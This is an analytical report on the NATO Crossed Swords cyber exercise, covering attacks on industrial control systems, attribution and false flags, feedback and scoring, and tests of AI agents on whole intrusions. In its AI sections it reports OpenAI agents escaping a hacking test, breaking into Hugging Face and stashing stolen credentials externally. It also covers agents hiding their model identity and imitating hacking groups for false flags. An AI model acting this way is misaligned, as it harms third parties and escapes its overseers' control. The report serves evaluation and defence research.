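4. **Understanding.** The attackers identify the terminal unit and learn which of its outputs controls which part of the supply.
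5. **Effect.** They command the unit to switch off the chosen part, and the power goes out.

An impatient team may skimp on the fourth stage and switch off everything it can reach. This will probably hit the right area, but also others it had no permission to affect. If the mission requires proportionate and confined effects, a blackout in the wrong district is a failure even when the attackers controlled the device perfectly.

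The published aim also doesn't specify how long the power has to stay off. Uljāns and Blumbergs's scenario is stricter, since the attackers must both damage the heating plant and prevent its recovery. The difference would matter in the invented mission against the naval base, where the fuel pumps had to stand idle for four hours. If staff could restart the pumps by hand after twenty minutes, the fleet would still sail with most of its fuel.

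### Realistic devices

The best evidence for realism is that some of the industrial attacks come from work on real infrastructure. Blumbergs describes how a red team attacked European energy and automation companies with their permission. The team disabled a designated part of a power grid and altered an industrial process. The operator limited the effects to one area of its working network, approved the team's plans and asked for regular reports.

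During this research, Blumbergs found three serious flaws in a Martem device widely used in the Baltic states and Finland. They scored 10.0, 8.8 and 8.2 on the standard ten-point severity scale. He reported them to the vendor and the authorities, and the organisers built the findings into Crossed Swords and Locked Shields. A Martem terminal unit also controls the exercise's power grid, so the trainees work on the same make of equipment as the team that attacked a real grid.

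The organisers also develop their own methods for studying such equipment. *Bbuzz* (Blumbergs and Vaarandi, 2017) presents a tool that helps researchers work out systematically how an unfamiliar network protocol is built and how devices respond to unusual messages. Blumbergs and colleagues cite it as part of the work behind the exercise's real-life vulnerabilities. Trainees follow the same process, finding a weakness and then showing that an attacker could use it.

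Known flaws can still be realistic targets after the manufacturer has fixed them because, as Blumbergs points out, operators of industrial systems often take a long time to install fixes, and some never do. A separate problem is that a trainee who has read his paper can recognise the flaw instead of discovering it.

The real operations were also easier than a hostile one in some respects. The red team had never seen the target networks, but it learned at the start which devices they used. The operator and the vendor then supplied equipment and helped build a reference network, on which the team developed its attacks. A hostile state might be able to buy the same equipment, but it could not normally ask the target's engineers how they had arranged it.

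*Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) finds a lack of reproducible, high-fidelity testbeds that cover office systems, control systems and industrial internet devices together, which makes it harder to study intrusions that begin in an office and end with a physical effect. Crossed Swords has covered the whole path from office to plant for years, but Blumbergs and colleagues describe each target in only a sentence or two, so an outside researcher could not rebuild one from their account.

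### Missing parts of the plant

*ICS-SimLab* (2025) discusses a physical testbed with a water tank, sensors and a controller, which other researchers had criticised as too simple even though it used real components. A small working water purification facility, at the other extreme, is highly realistic but impractical for others to copy.

The industrial systems in Crossed Swords seem to be on the simpler side. The published description of the power grid includes one named type of terminal unit, whereas a national grid has many substations, often with equipment from different makers and decades. An attacker who wants to black out a region may have to learn several systems and act on them at the same moment, and taking over one unit shows little about whether an attacker could do that.

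Locked Shields has recently used more equipment. For the 2026 edition, the Sans Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, built a power-generation system with close to 70 physical industrial devices and 100 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Sixteen teams were due to defend it, and their decisions would make turbines slow down and breakers open. If the hardware were divided among the teams, each would have only about four devices, but the centre has access to partners who can build larger systems. Public accounts don't say whether Crossed Swords uses any of this equipment.

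The effect of a command depends on the physical process behind the controller. Suppose a town draws 50 megawatts through two power lines, each of which can carry 60. If an attacker disconnects one line, the other carries the full load and the lights stay on. On a cold evening, when the town draws 80 megawatts, the same attack overloads the remaining line, its protection disconnects it, and the town loses power. A lamp wired to a terminal unit would go out in both cases, so trainees would not learn that they have to time the attack for when demand is high.

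The heating plant of Uljāns and Blumbergs shows that a range can be useful without simulating a physical process in detail. They simulate the heating with a simplified model that runs inside the same controller that regulates it, in a part of the program that participants may not touch. When an attack succeeds, the operator's screen shows a damaged plant, which the organisers can easily restore. Uljāns and Blumbergs argue, following earlier work, that a range doesn't need exact models of its sensors and actuators. Participants in a two-day training said that their knowledge and confidence had grown. That is good evidence that the range is useful for teaching, but the participants could not compare its behaviour with that of a real furnace.

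Physics matters much less for some Crossed Swords targets, because opening a door or using a stolen alarm code either works or doesn't. The unmanned vehicles actually drive and fly, so their physics is real. The doubts about realism apply mainly to the power grid, the railway and perhaps the ship, where the organisers may have simulated the part that breaks.

Some researchers think that simulation can fill much of this gap. *CoFacS* (2025), which simulates a complete factory, accepts that physical testbeds are the most realistic but argues that their high cost and inflexibility create a need for validated virtual ones. *An Emulation Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (2026) also notes that hardware-heavy testbeds are hard to scale, repeat and reconfigure. *A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (2026) lists VICSORT, an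 open-source virtual testbed that needs no industrial hardware. The organisers of Crossed Swords could connect a simulated grid to their real terminal units, which would make the consequences of an attack more realistic without installing transformers. But they would have to check the simulation against a real grid under abnormal conditions, because attackers try to create those conditions.

Many dangerous plants have separate safety systems that shut a process down when it leaves its permitted range. In the plants that *Safety Graph* (2026) models, certified documents specify in advance the sequence of protective barriers for each kind of fault. An attacker who controls the process still has to get past those barriers or exploit the plant's response, for example by provoking a shutdown.

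The published list of Crossed Swords targets mentions no separate safety system. The heating plant of Uljāns and Blumbergs has temperature and pressure limits, but the ordinary controller enforces them, so attackers who take over that controller also control the limits. In 2017, the attackers behind the Triton malware had to go further and change the logic of a plant's safety controllers, according to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025). According to the same survey, the most serious attacks, including Triton and Stuxnet, required deep knowledge of one vendor's equipment. Trainees gain some of this knowledge by working on real Siemens and Martem devices, but without safety controllers they can't practise changing safety logic, the step that made Triton so alarming.

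Protection can also leave gaps, but finding them takes skill. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents access to industrial controllers, includes a process with four connected tanks. The attacker has to keep one tank more than 85% full while another stays between 45% and 60%. Simply filling the tanks triggers a protective lockout, but it responds only when an upper tank exceeds 95%, so an attacker who understands the process can stay below that limit. *PLCBench* concludes that access to a controller doesn't guarantee lasting physical impact. Similarly, a Crossed Swords team that briefly controls a power supply may still be far from causing a lasting blackout.

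The blue team can decide whether an employee opens an attachment, but it cannot reproduce the daily activity of a large company, which might hide an intruder or expose one. A real control room would also have operators who notice that a breaker has opened, phone the substation and send somebody to close it. With so few role-players, the trainees probably meet much less of this resistance than a real attacker would.

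In one of the real operations, Blumbergs's team spent three days recording and studying traffic from a single industrial protocol. The entire 2019 Crossed Swords exercise lasted no longer than that, so instructors' hints and prepared weaknesses have to replace much of the study that such an attack requires. Blumbergs writes that a red team simulating a persistent adversary must pursue its target for as long as it takes, which an exercise with a fixed end date cannot allow.

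The exercise's short timeline also removes some of the risk. An intruder who studies a control network for months may face staff changes, equipment replacements and routine maintenance, any of which could expose the intrusion or cut off access. A team that needs access for only three days can take shortcuts that would fail in a longer operation.

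## What does attribution mean when the trainees are the attackers?

The players in Crossed Swords first have to find out who attacked Berylia. Then they have to attack in return without letting Crimsonia identify them. The two tasks require much of the same knowledge, since a forensics specialist who has just traced an intruder through a reused password will probably be more careful with her own passwords. But identifying the attacker is the goal of the first task and a failure in the second, so a test of AI agents would have to score the two separately.

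### From a machine to a government

Attribution can mean at least three findings. Technical attribution identifies the machines and tools used in an attack. Attribution to an actor identifies the people or organisation behind it, and often needs evidence from outside the victim's network, such as payment records or intercepted messages. Legal or political attribution by a state holds another state responsible. The legal test requires that the attackers belonged to that state or acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Even when its lawyers are satisfied that the test is met, a government may stay silent for political reasons.

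In an invented case, the breakers at a Berylian substation open at 02:10. The forensics sub-team finds a malicious program on an engineer's computer, and the computer's records show that the program received commands from a server at a hosting company in Revalia. The times match to the second. Within three hours the team has identified the computer, program and server used to open the breakers, so the technical attribution has succeeded.

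Berylia cannot attribute the attack to an actor. Somebody rented the server under a false name, and only the hosting company's records show where that person connected from. Revalia is neutral and takes weeks to answer requests for such records, but the operation lasts 24 hours. The program doesn't identify the actor either, because Crimsonia's navy, two criminal groups and many penetration testers all use it. Berylia also cannot blame Revalia, because the server's location shows only whose territory the traffic crossed.

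Berylia can still act, because some responses require less knowledge than others.

| Response | What Berylia has to establish |
|---|---|
| Block traffic from the server | Which server sent the orders |
| Ask Revalia to shut the server down | The same, with evidence that Revalia will accept |
| Enter the server | The same, plus a legal case for acting on neutral territory |
| Attack Crimsonia's networks | That Crimsonia is responsible as a state |

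The problem can also be physical. Blumbergs and colleagues mention that Crimsonia may fly a drone through a neutral country's airspace to reach its target.

The exercise mainly trains technical attribution, the only kind mentioned in the 2019 objectives. The players trace the attack through its intermediate servers, but they already know from the exercise's story whom to suspect.

### Hiding the red team's identity

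The players may also consider a no-flag or a false-flag operation. In a no-flag operation, the attackers try to leave nothing that links the operation to anybody. In a false-flag operation, they leave evidence that points to somebody else, for example by using another group's known techniques. The legality of posing as another group is in doubt, for example, when analysts can link that group to a third state with high certainty.

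If the red team imitates a group that everyone associates with Revalia, Crimsonia may retaliate against that third state. Such retaliation harms nobody on a range, so the players could easily treat a false flag as a technical trick unless the lawyers object.

Staying hidden also protects the red team, because an opponent who identifies it can retaliate. The January 2020 edition included a "hackback" situation in which an offensive operation met countermeasures, according to CybExer (2020), a company that helped run the exercise.

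Still, the exercise could test more strictly how well the players conceal their identity. The yellow team shows them what neutral and hostile observers could detect, but an observer can detect an intrusion without knowing who is behind it. The blue team's role-players know who is attacking them, and the published design assigns nobody to identify the attackers from the evidence alone.

Intelligence services have sources beyond the technical traces, so a false flag may not fool them. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that the aim can instead be to make the public doubt the official attribution, which weakens the political will to respond. Even a better test would miss this purpose, because a range has no public to persuade.

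### AI agents as investigators

An AI agent acting as investigator should identify the correct source, state a confidence that matches how often it is right, and avoid acting on a planted trail. So far, the evidence is best for tracing the source.

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days. The disclosure is the company's own account and gives no error rate. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used GLM-5.2, which it could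 run on its own machines. An agent's score as an investigator may therefore depend partly on its provider's safeguards.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six models more strictly, with less favourable results. The models had to reconstruct attacks from the logs of Linux, Windows, corporate and cloud systems. The 69 cases had 849 steps, and the best configuration completed only 39.6% of the steps without an earlier failure. Smaller models often failed to use evidence they had retrieved, while larger ones used it but put it in the wrong order. Noise also lowered scores. On attacks of 6 to 15 steps, GPT-5.5's score for grounding its account in evidence fell from 0.92 with clean logs to 0.54 with raw ones. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are probably too low for current agents. They also don't contradict Hugging Face's experience, since a timeline can be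 useful to an investigator even if not every step is right.

Models may name a culprit too readily. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found that GPT-5 linked activity to groups with 89% accuracy but scored only 0.68 at detecting false flags, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and GPT-5 is more than a year old. But Meng and colleagues also describe models treating widely available tools as if they identified one group. In the invented case, a model that did this might blame Crimsonia's navy because of the program on the engineer's computer.

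A wrong answer does less harm if the agent states how unsure it is. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, measures how well models do this using the Brier score, among other metrics. For a single claim, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better.

Suppose two agents each investigate ten attacks and name the right source in six. One states 90% confidence every time, which gives an average score of 0.33. The other states 60% every time and scores 0.24. A commander who trusts the first agent's confidence and acts on its answers would expect to attack the wrong party once in ten times, but would do so four times.

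Measuring how well an agent resists planted trails requires paired runs. The organisers could give an agent the same investigation twice, once with only true evidence and once with a trail that leads to an innocent server, and count how often it enters that server. *ATOBench* (2026) uses this kind of design for agents that check systems for vulnerabilities, changing only the visible evidence and keeping the task, target, tools and budget the same. An agent that never enters any server would pass the planted-trail test, so the organisers would also have to count how often it acts when the evidence is sound.

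Evaluators should score what the agent does as well as what it reports. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Prinos and colleagues that agents keep acting on false evidence even when they identify the trap. An agent could therefore note its suspicion in the final report and still attack a server because of that evidence.

### AI agents as intruders

When the intruder is an AI agent, defenders also have to identify the model and its harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an agent had broken in but not which model powered it.

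The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when staff investigating strange activity in its systems found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had also come across the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

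*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that the evidence is split between two parties. The victim sees the attack, the model's provider sees the customer account behind it, and neither sees both. The case also shows that identifying the actor may not reveal its intent. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, but a government that traced a similar intrusion to a foreign company might have assumed it was deliberate.

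Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent to the account running it. An authorised investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the model provider to search its logs from that time for the same content. A match identifies the account. The method requires a provider that keeps logs and cooperates, and it doesn't cover operators who run a model on their own hardware.

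Defenders can sometimes recognise the model without help from its provider. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that hold something an intruder wants, such as credentials, and demand information before releasing it. Some ask for the model's name as if this were a normal part of connecting. Others require a written justification, which a classifier compares with samples from known models. Using both kinds of evidence, the method identified the right model out of 15 in about 90% of runs. Other decoys measured how the harness handled events such as slow commands, and identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

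Most successful identifications of models came from agents giving their real names. Writing style alone identified the model in 45 to 54% of runs, compared with 7% for a random guess. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model in 77% of the runs with a false name, against 81% for the same six models without the instruction. Agent activity therefore has recognisable traits that at least this simple form of concealment doesn't remove. But many customers use the same model, so identifying it reveals little about who was behind the attack.

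AI agents might also make false flags easier to carry out. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Claude Opus 4.6, the published profiles of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. The model carried out 20 attacks on two ranges, each with an AI defender. Its opening moves were the same whatever the profile. Techniques typical of a group appeared only later, in the ten attacks on a company network where the agents got far enough. In those attacks, 55 to 80% of the observed techniques, depending on the group, also appeared in that group's official profile.

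Balassone and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that false-flag operations become "trivially accessible to any actor with model access". Hacking groups share many techniques, so a considerable overlap could arise without any imitation, and the figure would be more informative if compared with each attack's overlap with the other four profiles. None of the attacks used custom malware or encrypted command channels, which real analysts would look for. The experiments measured how many machines the agents compromised, which techniques they used and how quickly the defender noticed, but no analysts were asked to name the group.

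A match in technique seems to be weaker evidence of who attacked when imitation is easy. Suppose Berylia starts out 60% sure that Crimsonia attacked it. An attack by Crimsonia would match Crimsonia's known techniques 80% of the time, and an attack by anyone else would match them 10% of the time. If the attack matches, Berylia should be 92% sure (0.48 divided by 0.52). Now suppose half of the other possible attackers use agents to imitate Crimsonia, and their attacks also match 80% of the time. Attacks by anyone other than Crimsonia then match 45% of the time overall, so the same evidence should leave Berylia only 73% sure (0.48 divided by 0.66).

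To measure concealment at Crossed Swords, the organisers could give the traces of an attack to analysts who don't know whether people or agents carried it out. The analysts would name a source and state their confidence. The organisers would then measure how often the analysts are right compared with chance, how long they take, and how often they blame an innocent party. Wrong accusations should be counted separately, because an agent that leaves the analysts undecided does less damage than one that gets Revalia blamed. A human red team on the same range would provide the baseline.

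### Planted evidence with one known answer

The main weakness of all such tests is that the organisers plant the evidence and know the answer. This makes scoring easy, but the tests measure tracing better than judgement, because every trail leads somewhere a developer chose and an investigator can assume the case has a solution.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has the same advantage and the same limit. Its 7,542 questions are generated from graphs of linked security events, and each uses one event as the background and another as the answer. A computer can therefore mark the answers, but "nobody can tell from these logs" is never the right one. *SherAgent* (2026), a study at the security centre of a major internet company, reports that in real investigations the chains of cause and effect are fragmented, and people still sort thousands of alerts a day by hand.

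Crossed Swords also introduces a bias, because its published scenarios cast Crimsonia as the aggressor. An AI agent may have seen these scenarios in training and could name Crimsonia without reading any logs. Its answer would look well calibrated even if it claimed 99% confidence.

The organisers could vary the culprit and include cases with too little evidence to name one. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) takes a similar approach with a malware attribution method that can decline to answer. It removes each hacking group from the training data in turn to test how the method handles an unfamiliar group. Measuring calibration would also take many more cases than a yearly exercise provides, since one attack a year is too few to show whether an agent is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

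Even with hundreds of varied cases, the scenario writers would decide how often false flags appear. If they put a false flag in one case out of ten, an agent can learn to expect that rate and score well. Nobody knows the rate among real attacks, partly because nobody has discovered the most successful false flags.

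## How does the exercise judge performance?

The white team judges the red team by how far it gets towards the mission's objectives. The organisers don't seem to have published a points scheme for Crossed Swords, and they may never have used one. *Improving and Measuring Learning Effectiveness at Cyber Defence Exercises* (Maennel, 2017) reports that in 2017 the sub-team leaders and the yellow team told players informally how they were doing, and that the exercise ended with a short debriefing. Apart from a survey that year, nobody measured what the players had learned.

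### Objectives instead of points

Points would have little use at Crossed Swords because there is only one red team, and its sub-teams are branches of a single unit that don't compete. NATO Allied Command Transformation said the goal of the 2023 edition was to "practice and experiment", and a scoreboard could lead players to stick to methods they already knew.

The red team achieved complete success only once up to 2019. This is hard to interpret because Blumbergs and colleagues don't say how many objectives each mission had or how many the team missed in the other editions. Meeting one objective out of ten would count as partial completion, and so would meeting nine. The record therefore suggests that the missions were hard, but it doesn't show how good the attackers were. There were also too few editions to estimate a success rate.

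Progress is also hard to judge during the exercise. An objective can take many steps, which the sub-teams divide among themselves, and the difficulty of each step depends on who attempts it.

The US military exercise Cyber Flag used closer observation. At least three observers sat with the participants and entered their actions in a database, according to C4ISRNET (2017). Assessors could then play back an event and decide whether the team had responded correctly. The observers were there to help validate teams. The liaisons at Crossed Swords also watch the sub-teams, but they give hints, which makes them less suitable as examiners.

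### How Frankenstack shows attackers their mistakes

The players get more detailed feedback on stealth than on overall progress. In the first editions, yellow-team analysts searched the records mostly by hand and presented the most noteworthy findings at the end of each day. By then, attackers had probably forgotten the details of what they had done. The analysts were also inconsistent about which attacks they followed up.

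The organisers therefore built Frankenstack, a set of mostly open-source monitoring tools, and first used it in 2017. Markus Kont, the developer of Frankenstack, explained in CCDCOE's *New Research on Red-Teaming Technical Capabilities and Cyber Defence Exercises* (2017) that red-team members are typically not experts in monitoring and don't know how visible they are to defenders. Pihelgas's *Automating Defences against Cyber Operations in Computer Networks* (2021) reprints the 2017 paper in which Kont and colleagues presented the system.

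Frankenstack can use several kinds of data. The range's virtual switches send it a copy of the network traffic, including traffic inside the target networks that never passes an outer firewall. Routers can supply flow records, which show which machines communicated and how much data they exchanged, but not the content. The developers soon stopped using these records because their traffic analysis tools produced much the same information. The target machines send logs of events such as website visits and commands, and figures on processor and memory use. The yellow team's decoys also provide data.

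One action by an attacker can leave many entries in these records. A correlation program combines related entries and turns them into short, readable descriptions. For example, it reduces a long line of user numbers and folder names to a note that an administrator account ran a command on a certain machine over a remote connection. If the attacker runs twenty more commands in the same way, the players don't need a separate alert for each. The program can wait only briefly for related entries, since the players should see the alert while they still remember what they did.

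In 2017, this process left about 2.4% of the events for the players to read:

| Source | Events | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection on network traffic | 23,790 | 616 |
| Commands run on Linux machines | 2,962 | 40 |
| Web server logs | 1,908 | 35 |
| Total | 28,660 | 691 |

The players saw the alerts on large screens in the training room and on a web page, where they could filter out anything unrelated to their current attack. An attacker who had set off an alert could change methods and try again. The white team also watched the screens to follow the red team's progress and control the pace of the scenario.

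During the exercise, the yellow team hid one display from the players, a map of the network that showed each attack as an arrow. The map would have revealed the network's layout, which the players were supposed to discover themselves. After the exercise, the organisers replayed the attacks on this map in condensed form. The players could then see, for example, that their hidden programs had sent regular signals during otherwise quiet nights.

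Such thorough monitoring is practical because the trainees are attackers. In Locked Shields, the trainees are defenders who control their own machines and could switch off the monitoring tools.

Alerts are an imperfect record of an attack. Pihelgas writes that the yellow team struggled to distinguish attackers from victims automatically. Some detection rules respond to stolen data leaving a machine, and Frankenstack would have labelled that machine the attacker because it sent the data. A developer of the detection software raised the problem with the people who write the rules, and they added a field that identifies the target.

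In 2025, players received immediate feedback through a platform called the "Wall of OPSEC Failures" (OPSEC means operational security) and attended a briefing each afternoon. Bencherchali reports in *Crossed Swords 2025* that some attacks evaded Splunk's detection tools. A sub-team that set off few alerts may therefore have been stealthy, used methods the detection rules didn't cover, or done very little.

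### The 2017 evaluation

Kont and colleagues evaluated Frankenstack by observing the players, interviewing them during breaks and sending them an online survey. Of the 27 players, 14 responded. Just under half had attended other exercises, none of which had a similar system.

| Subject | Responses |
|---|---|
| Usefulness of the feedback for learning | 79% found it useful, 21% were neutral |
| Speed of the feedback | 77% about right, 15% too slow, 8% too fast |
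| Whether alerts were accurate and sufficient | 57% agreed, 43% were neutral |
| Learning about detection | 45% learned a lot about how defenders could detect their actions |
| Stealth | 30% attacked more carefully than they normally would |
| Distraction | 64% were not distracted, 30% were |
| Effect on team communication | 50% positive, 21% negative, the rest neutral |
| Change in skills | 87% reported an improvement, 13% no significant change |

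Blumbergs and colleagues later summarised the survey more favourably. They wrote that most players checked the large screens about every 45 minutes, and that most learned more about how defenders could detect them. In the original results, 38% checked the screens every 30 to 50 minutes and another 38% "every 60 minutes or less", which is ambiguous. Only 45% had learned a lot about detection, about six people if all 14 answered the question. Blumbergs and colleagues may have also counted the 30% who said they had been more careful.

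Alerts arrive almost immediately, so a player who checks a screen every 45 minutes misses much of their benefit. But players also opened the alerts on their own computers when they tried a new attack, which is probably when quick feedback helps most.

The feedback had some unintended effects. Alerts sometimes included a machine's name, which revealed the machine's purpose before the players had worked it out. Some players knowingly used more conspicuous methods as the deadline approached. Another told Maennel that "every time I got spotted, I changed my IP" (network address). Changing the address may help an attacker avoid a block, but it doesn't make the attack less conspicuous.

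### Perceived learning and actual skill

The survey measured what the players thought they had learned. Nobody tested their skills before and after the exercise, and no comparison group worked without Frankenstack. The 13 players who didn't respond may have been less enthusiastic than those who did. Some of the evaluators had also built Frankenstack.

Although 79% of respondents found the feedback useful, only 37% told Maennel that they learned more effectively than in exercises without such tools. The other 63% saw no difference. These comparisons are hard to interpret because more than half of the respondents had never attended another exercise.

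Maennel also checked which of four targets the red team took over. A developer had chosen them before the exercise, one for each combination of easy or hard to reach and easy or hard to exploit. The red team took over the two rated easy to exploit, the mail server and the central firewall, but neither of the two rated hard to exploit. Maennel concluded that the network may have been too complex for the players and that instant feedback had not helped them reach the harder targets.

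Four targets are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a team without feedback might have done worse. But the result suggests that the 87% who reported better skills may well have improved and still not been good enough for the harder targets.

Good training can make a team's performance look worse. Kont and colleagues point out that an experienced network administrator would exploit network protocols more effectively than a novice, and probably less visibly, but might learn nothing new. If the sub-team's leader gives the task to a novice, the team is more likely to miss the objective and set off alerts. That could be the right decision in an exercise, but an evaluator measuring the team's best performance would want the administrator to do it.

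Only 64% of respondents said they had enough help when they didn't know how to proceed, and some wasted time on targets that weren't vulnerable. Kont and colleagues therefore recommended more tips, regular pauses for the team to share its findings, and work in groups of two or three. These changes would probably improve the training but, like the liaisons' hints, would make it harder to judge what participants can do unaided.

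### How Locked Shields scores defenders

Locked Shields is a competition between defending teams, so it needs a common score. *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises* (Pihelgas, 2019) describes the part of the score that measures whether each team keeps its services running. The organisers also scored teams on their defence against attacks, their incident and situation reports, and their responses to events in the scenario.

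In 2018, a team could earn up to 20,000 points for availability, about a third of all positive points. It could lose roughly as many through successful attacks. Pihelgas doesn't give separate weights for the reports and scenario events.

Each service has a weight *W*, which is the most points it can earn. If the service works for a fraction *U* of the exercise, the team receives:

```
points = W × W^(U − 1) = W^U
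```

A service worth 1,000 points earns about 933 points if it works 99% of the time, 501 points at 90% and only 32 points at 50%. It therefore loses half its points if it is down for about an hour and a half of the 16 hours of play. Pihelgas justifies this harsh penalty on the grounds that real organisations commonly expect their systems to be available about 99.9% of the time. Important services also lose a larger share of their points, since a service worth only 100 points would still earn 63 at 90%.

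The organisers use an automated system to check the teams' services because there are too many to check by hand. In 2018, each of the 22 teams had 1,425 monitored services on 140 machines, and the system made 34 million checks.

The CCDCOE redesigned the scoring for 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to its announcement, *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). The announcement gives no new weights and doesn't explain how the organisers measure either quality. For 2026, SecurityWeek named the three highest-scoring teams in no particular order. This may mean the organisers now put less emphasis on winning, but teams outside the exercise can learn little from an unranked list.

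### Do the points measure skill?

Teams have tried to earn points without providing the services. Some set up programs that answered any request, and others replaced a working website with a static copy that looked the same but did not use the database. The organisers responded with more thorough checks. To test an online shop, for example, the scoring system logs in, puts items in the basket, pays and confirms that the shop has saved the order.

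The scoring system also has to disguise its checks. A team that recognised the system's network address could let the checks through and block everyone else, including the shop's customers. The system therefore changes its address every five to ten minutes and imitates an ordinary web browser.

Points can also discourage learning. Teams in 2017 lost points for asking to restore a machine to its original state, and Maennel found that some struggled to repair their services instead of accepting the mistake and learning from it. *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022) uses Locked Shields as a case study of how to balance such scores.

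Maennel proposed measuring how quickly teams respond. The method records when an attack starts and succeeds, and when the defenders notice it, begin to respond and resolve it. If the intervals between these times shrink over repeated attacks, the team has probably learned.

At Locked Shields 2017, Maennel tried the method on an attack meant to spill fuel at an airport's fuelling station. Of the 19 teams, 13 prevented any spill, two stopped a spill before all the fuel was gone, and four lost all their fuel. One team needed 3 minutes and 39 seconds to stop its first spill and 6 minutes and 44 seconds to stop its second. By the end of the next day, it needed seven seconds, even though the attackers had used different methods. These times are better evidence of learning than survey answers, although by then the team also knew which system to watch.

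The trial also showed that participants' own reports can be unreliable. The scoring system recorded the same team stopping its first spill at 07:44, but the team reported first noticing suspicious activity at 09:00. Maennel suspected that the members who stopped the spill hadn't told the others. If a team can be wrong by more than an hour about when it noticed an attack, its members may also misjudge how much their skills have improved.

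The organisers of Crossed Swords could time attackers in a similar way, but only if the attackers faced several comparable targets. The organisers deliberately vary the targets, so a faster second attack might only mean that the second target was easier.

Smeets and Achberger raise a broader doubt about exercise scores. Locked Shields ends after a few days and has a winner, whereas real cyber operations continue and seldom have a clear one. A team that does well has shown it can defend a network for two days, but it might not be able to keep that up for a year.

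### Why a defender's score can't be reversed

The points that defenders lose are a poor measure of attackers' performance, because defenders lose availability points for any downtime, while attackers need to cause a particular effect at a particular time.

In the invented mission against the Crimsonian naval base, the red team has to keep the fuel pumps idle from hour 20 to hour 24. Suppose the pumps are worth 1,000 points under the Locked Shields formula. If the red team succeeds and disturbs nothing else, the pumps will have worked for 20 of the 24 hours, and Crimsonia keeps 316 points. A reversed score would give the red team the other 684.

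If the red team never reaches the pumps but knocks ten public websites offline for the whole day, and each site is worth 200 points, Crimsonia loses 1,990 points. The reversed score would be almost three times the 684 points for the successful mission, even though the fleet sails with full tanks and the attack has harmed uninvolved people. The red team would also receive 684 points for stopping the pumps from hour 0 to hour 4, and the fleet would still sail.

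The reversed score is no better at measuring espionage. An intruder who copies the navy's plans without interrupting any service would score zero. The score also wouldn't measure stealth, since it would be the same whether or not Crimsonia detected the intrusion and traced it to Berylia.

Some downtime has nothing to do with the attackers. Defenders may break a service while trying to secure it, or lock a system down so tightly that users can't reach it. It makes sense for defenders to lose points for this, because keeping the service available is their job, but the attackers haven't earned any. Pihelgas proposed comparing the availability results with the red team's reports to detect cheating by defenders. The same comparison could help identify which downtime the attackers caused, but at the time it required manual analysis.

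Locked Shields deducts points from defending teams for successful attacks. These deductions are closer to an attacker's score because they depend on what the red team achieved. But every defending team faces roughly the same attacks, so the deductions can only be used to compare defences. To compare attackers, the organisers would need several red teams to attack the same defence.

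## How are AI agents tested on whole intrusions today?

An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses a command, the software executes it, and the model reads the result and chooses the next one. Agents are easier to compare than human attackers because testers can restore a range after each attempt and have several models each attack the same network ten times. Crossed Swords, by contrast, has one red team and usually one attempt a year.

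The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the best-documented public tests of AI agents on whole intrusions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest range in all 12 attempts. No human defenders opposed it, and a configuration mistake gave it a head start.

### From single challenges to whole attacks

Testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete the institute's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

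*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set of narrow tests on every attempt. AISI estimates each would take an expert at least eight hours. The model completed a whole simulated attack on a company network in only six of ten attempts.

A model can do well on single tasks and still fail at a whole intrusion, because its chance of success falls with each additional step it has to complete. If an agent succeeds at each step 90% of the time and every step has to work, it will complete ten steps in a row 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10) and 32 steps only 3% of the time. To complete 32 steps in half of its attempts, it needs a success rate of about 98% per step.

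Success on single steps predicts success on a whole intrusion less closely than this, because agents can try again or take another route. If the same agent gets two independent tries at each step, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes all 32 steps 72% of the time. But tries are rarely independent, since an agent that doesn't understand a system may fail the same way twice. A score on single challenges therefore can't be converted into a success rate for whole intrusions, and testers have to run the whole attack.

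### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI has published results for three named ranges:

| Range | Attack | Defence | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a small corporate network in 32 steps | No defenders or defensive tools | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
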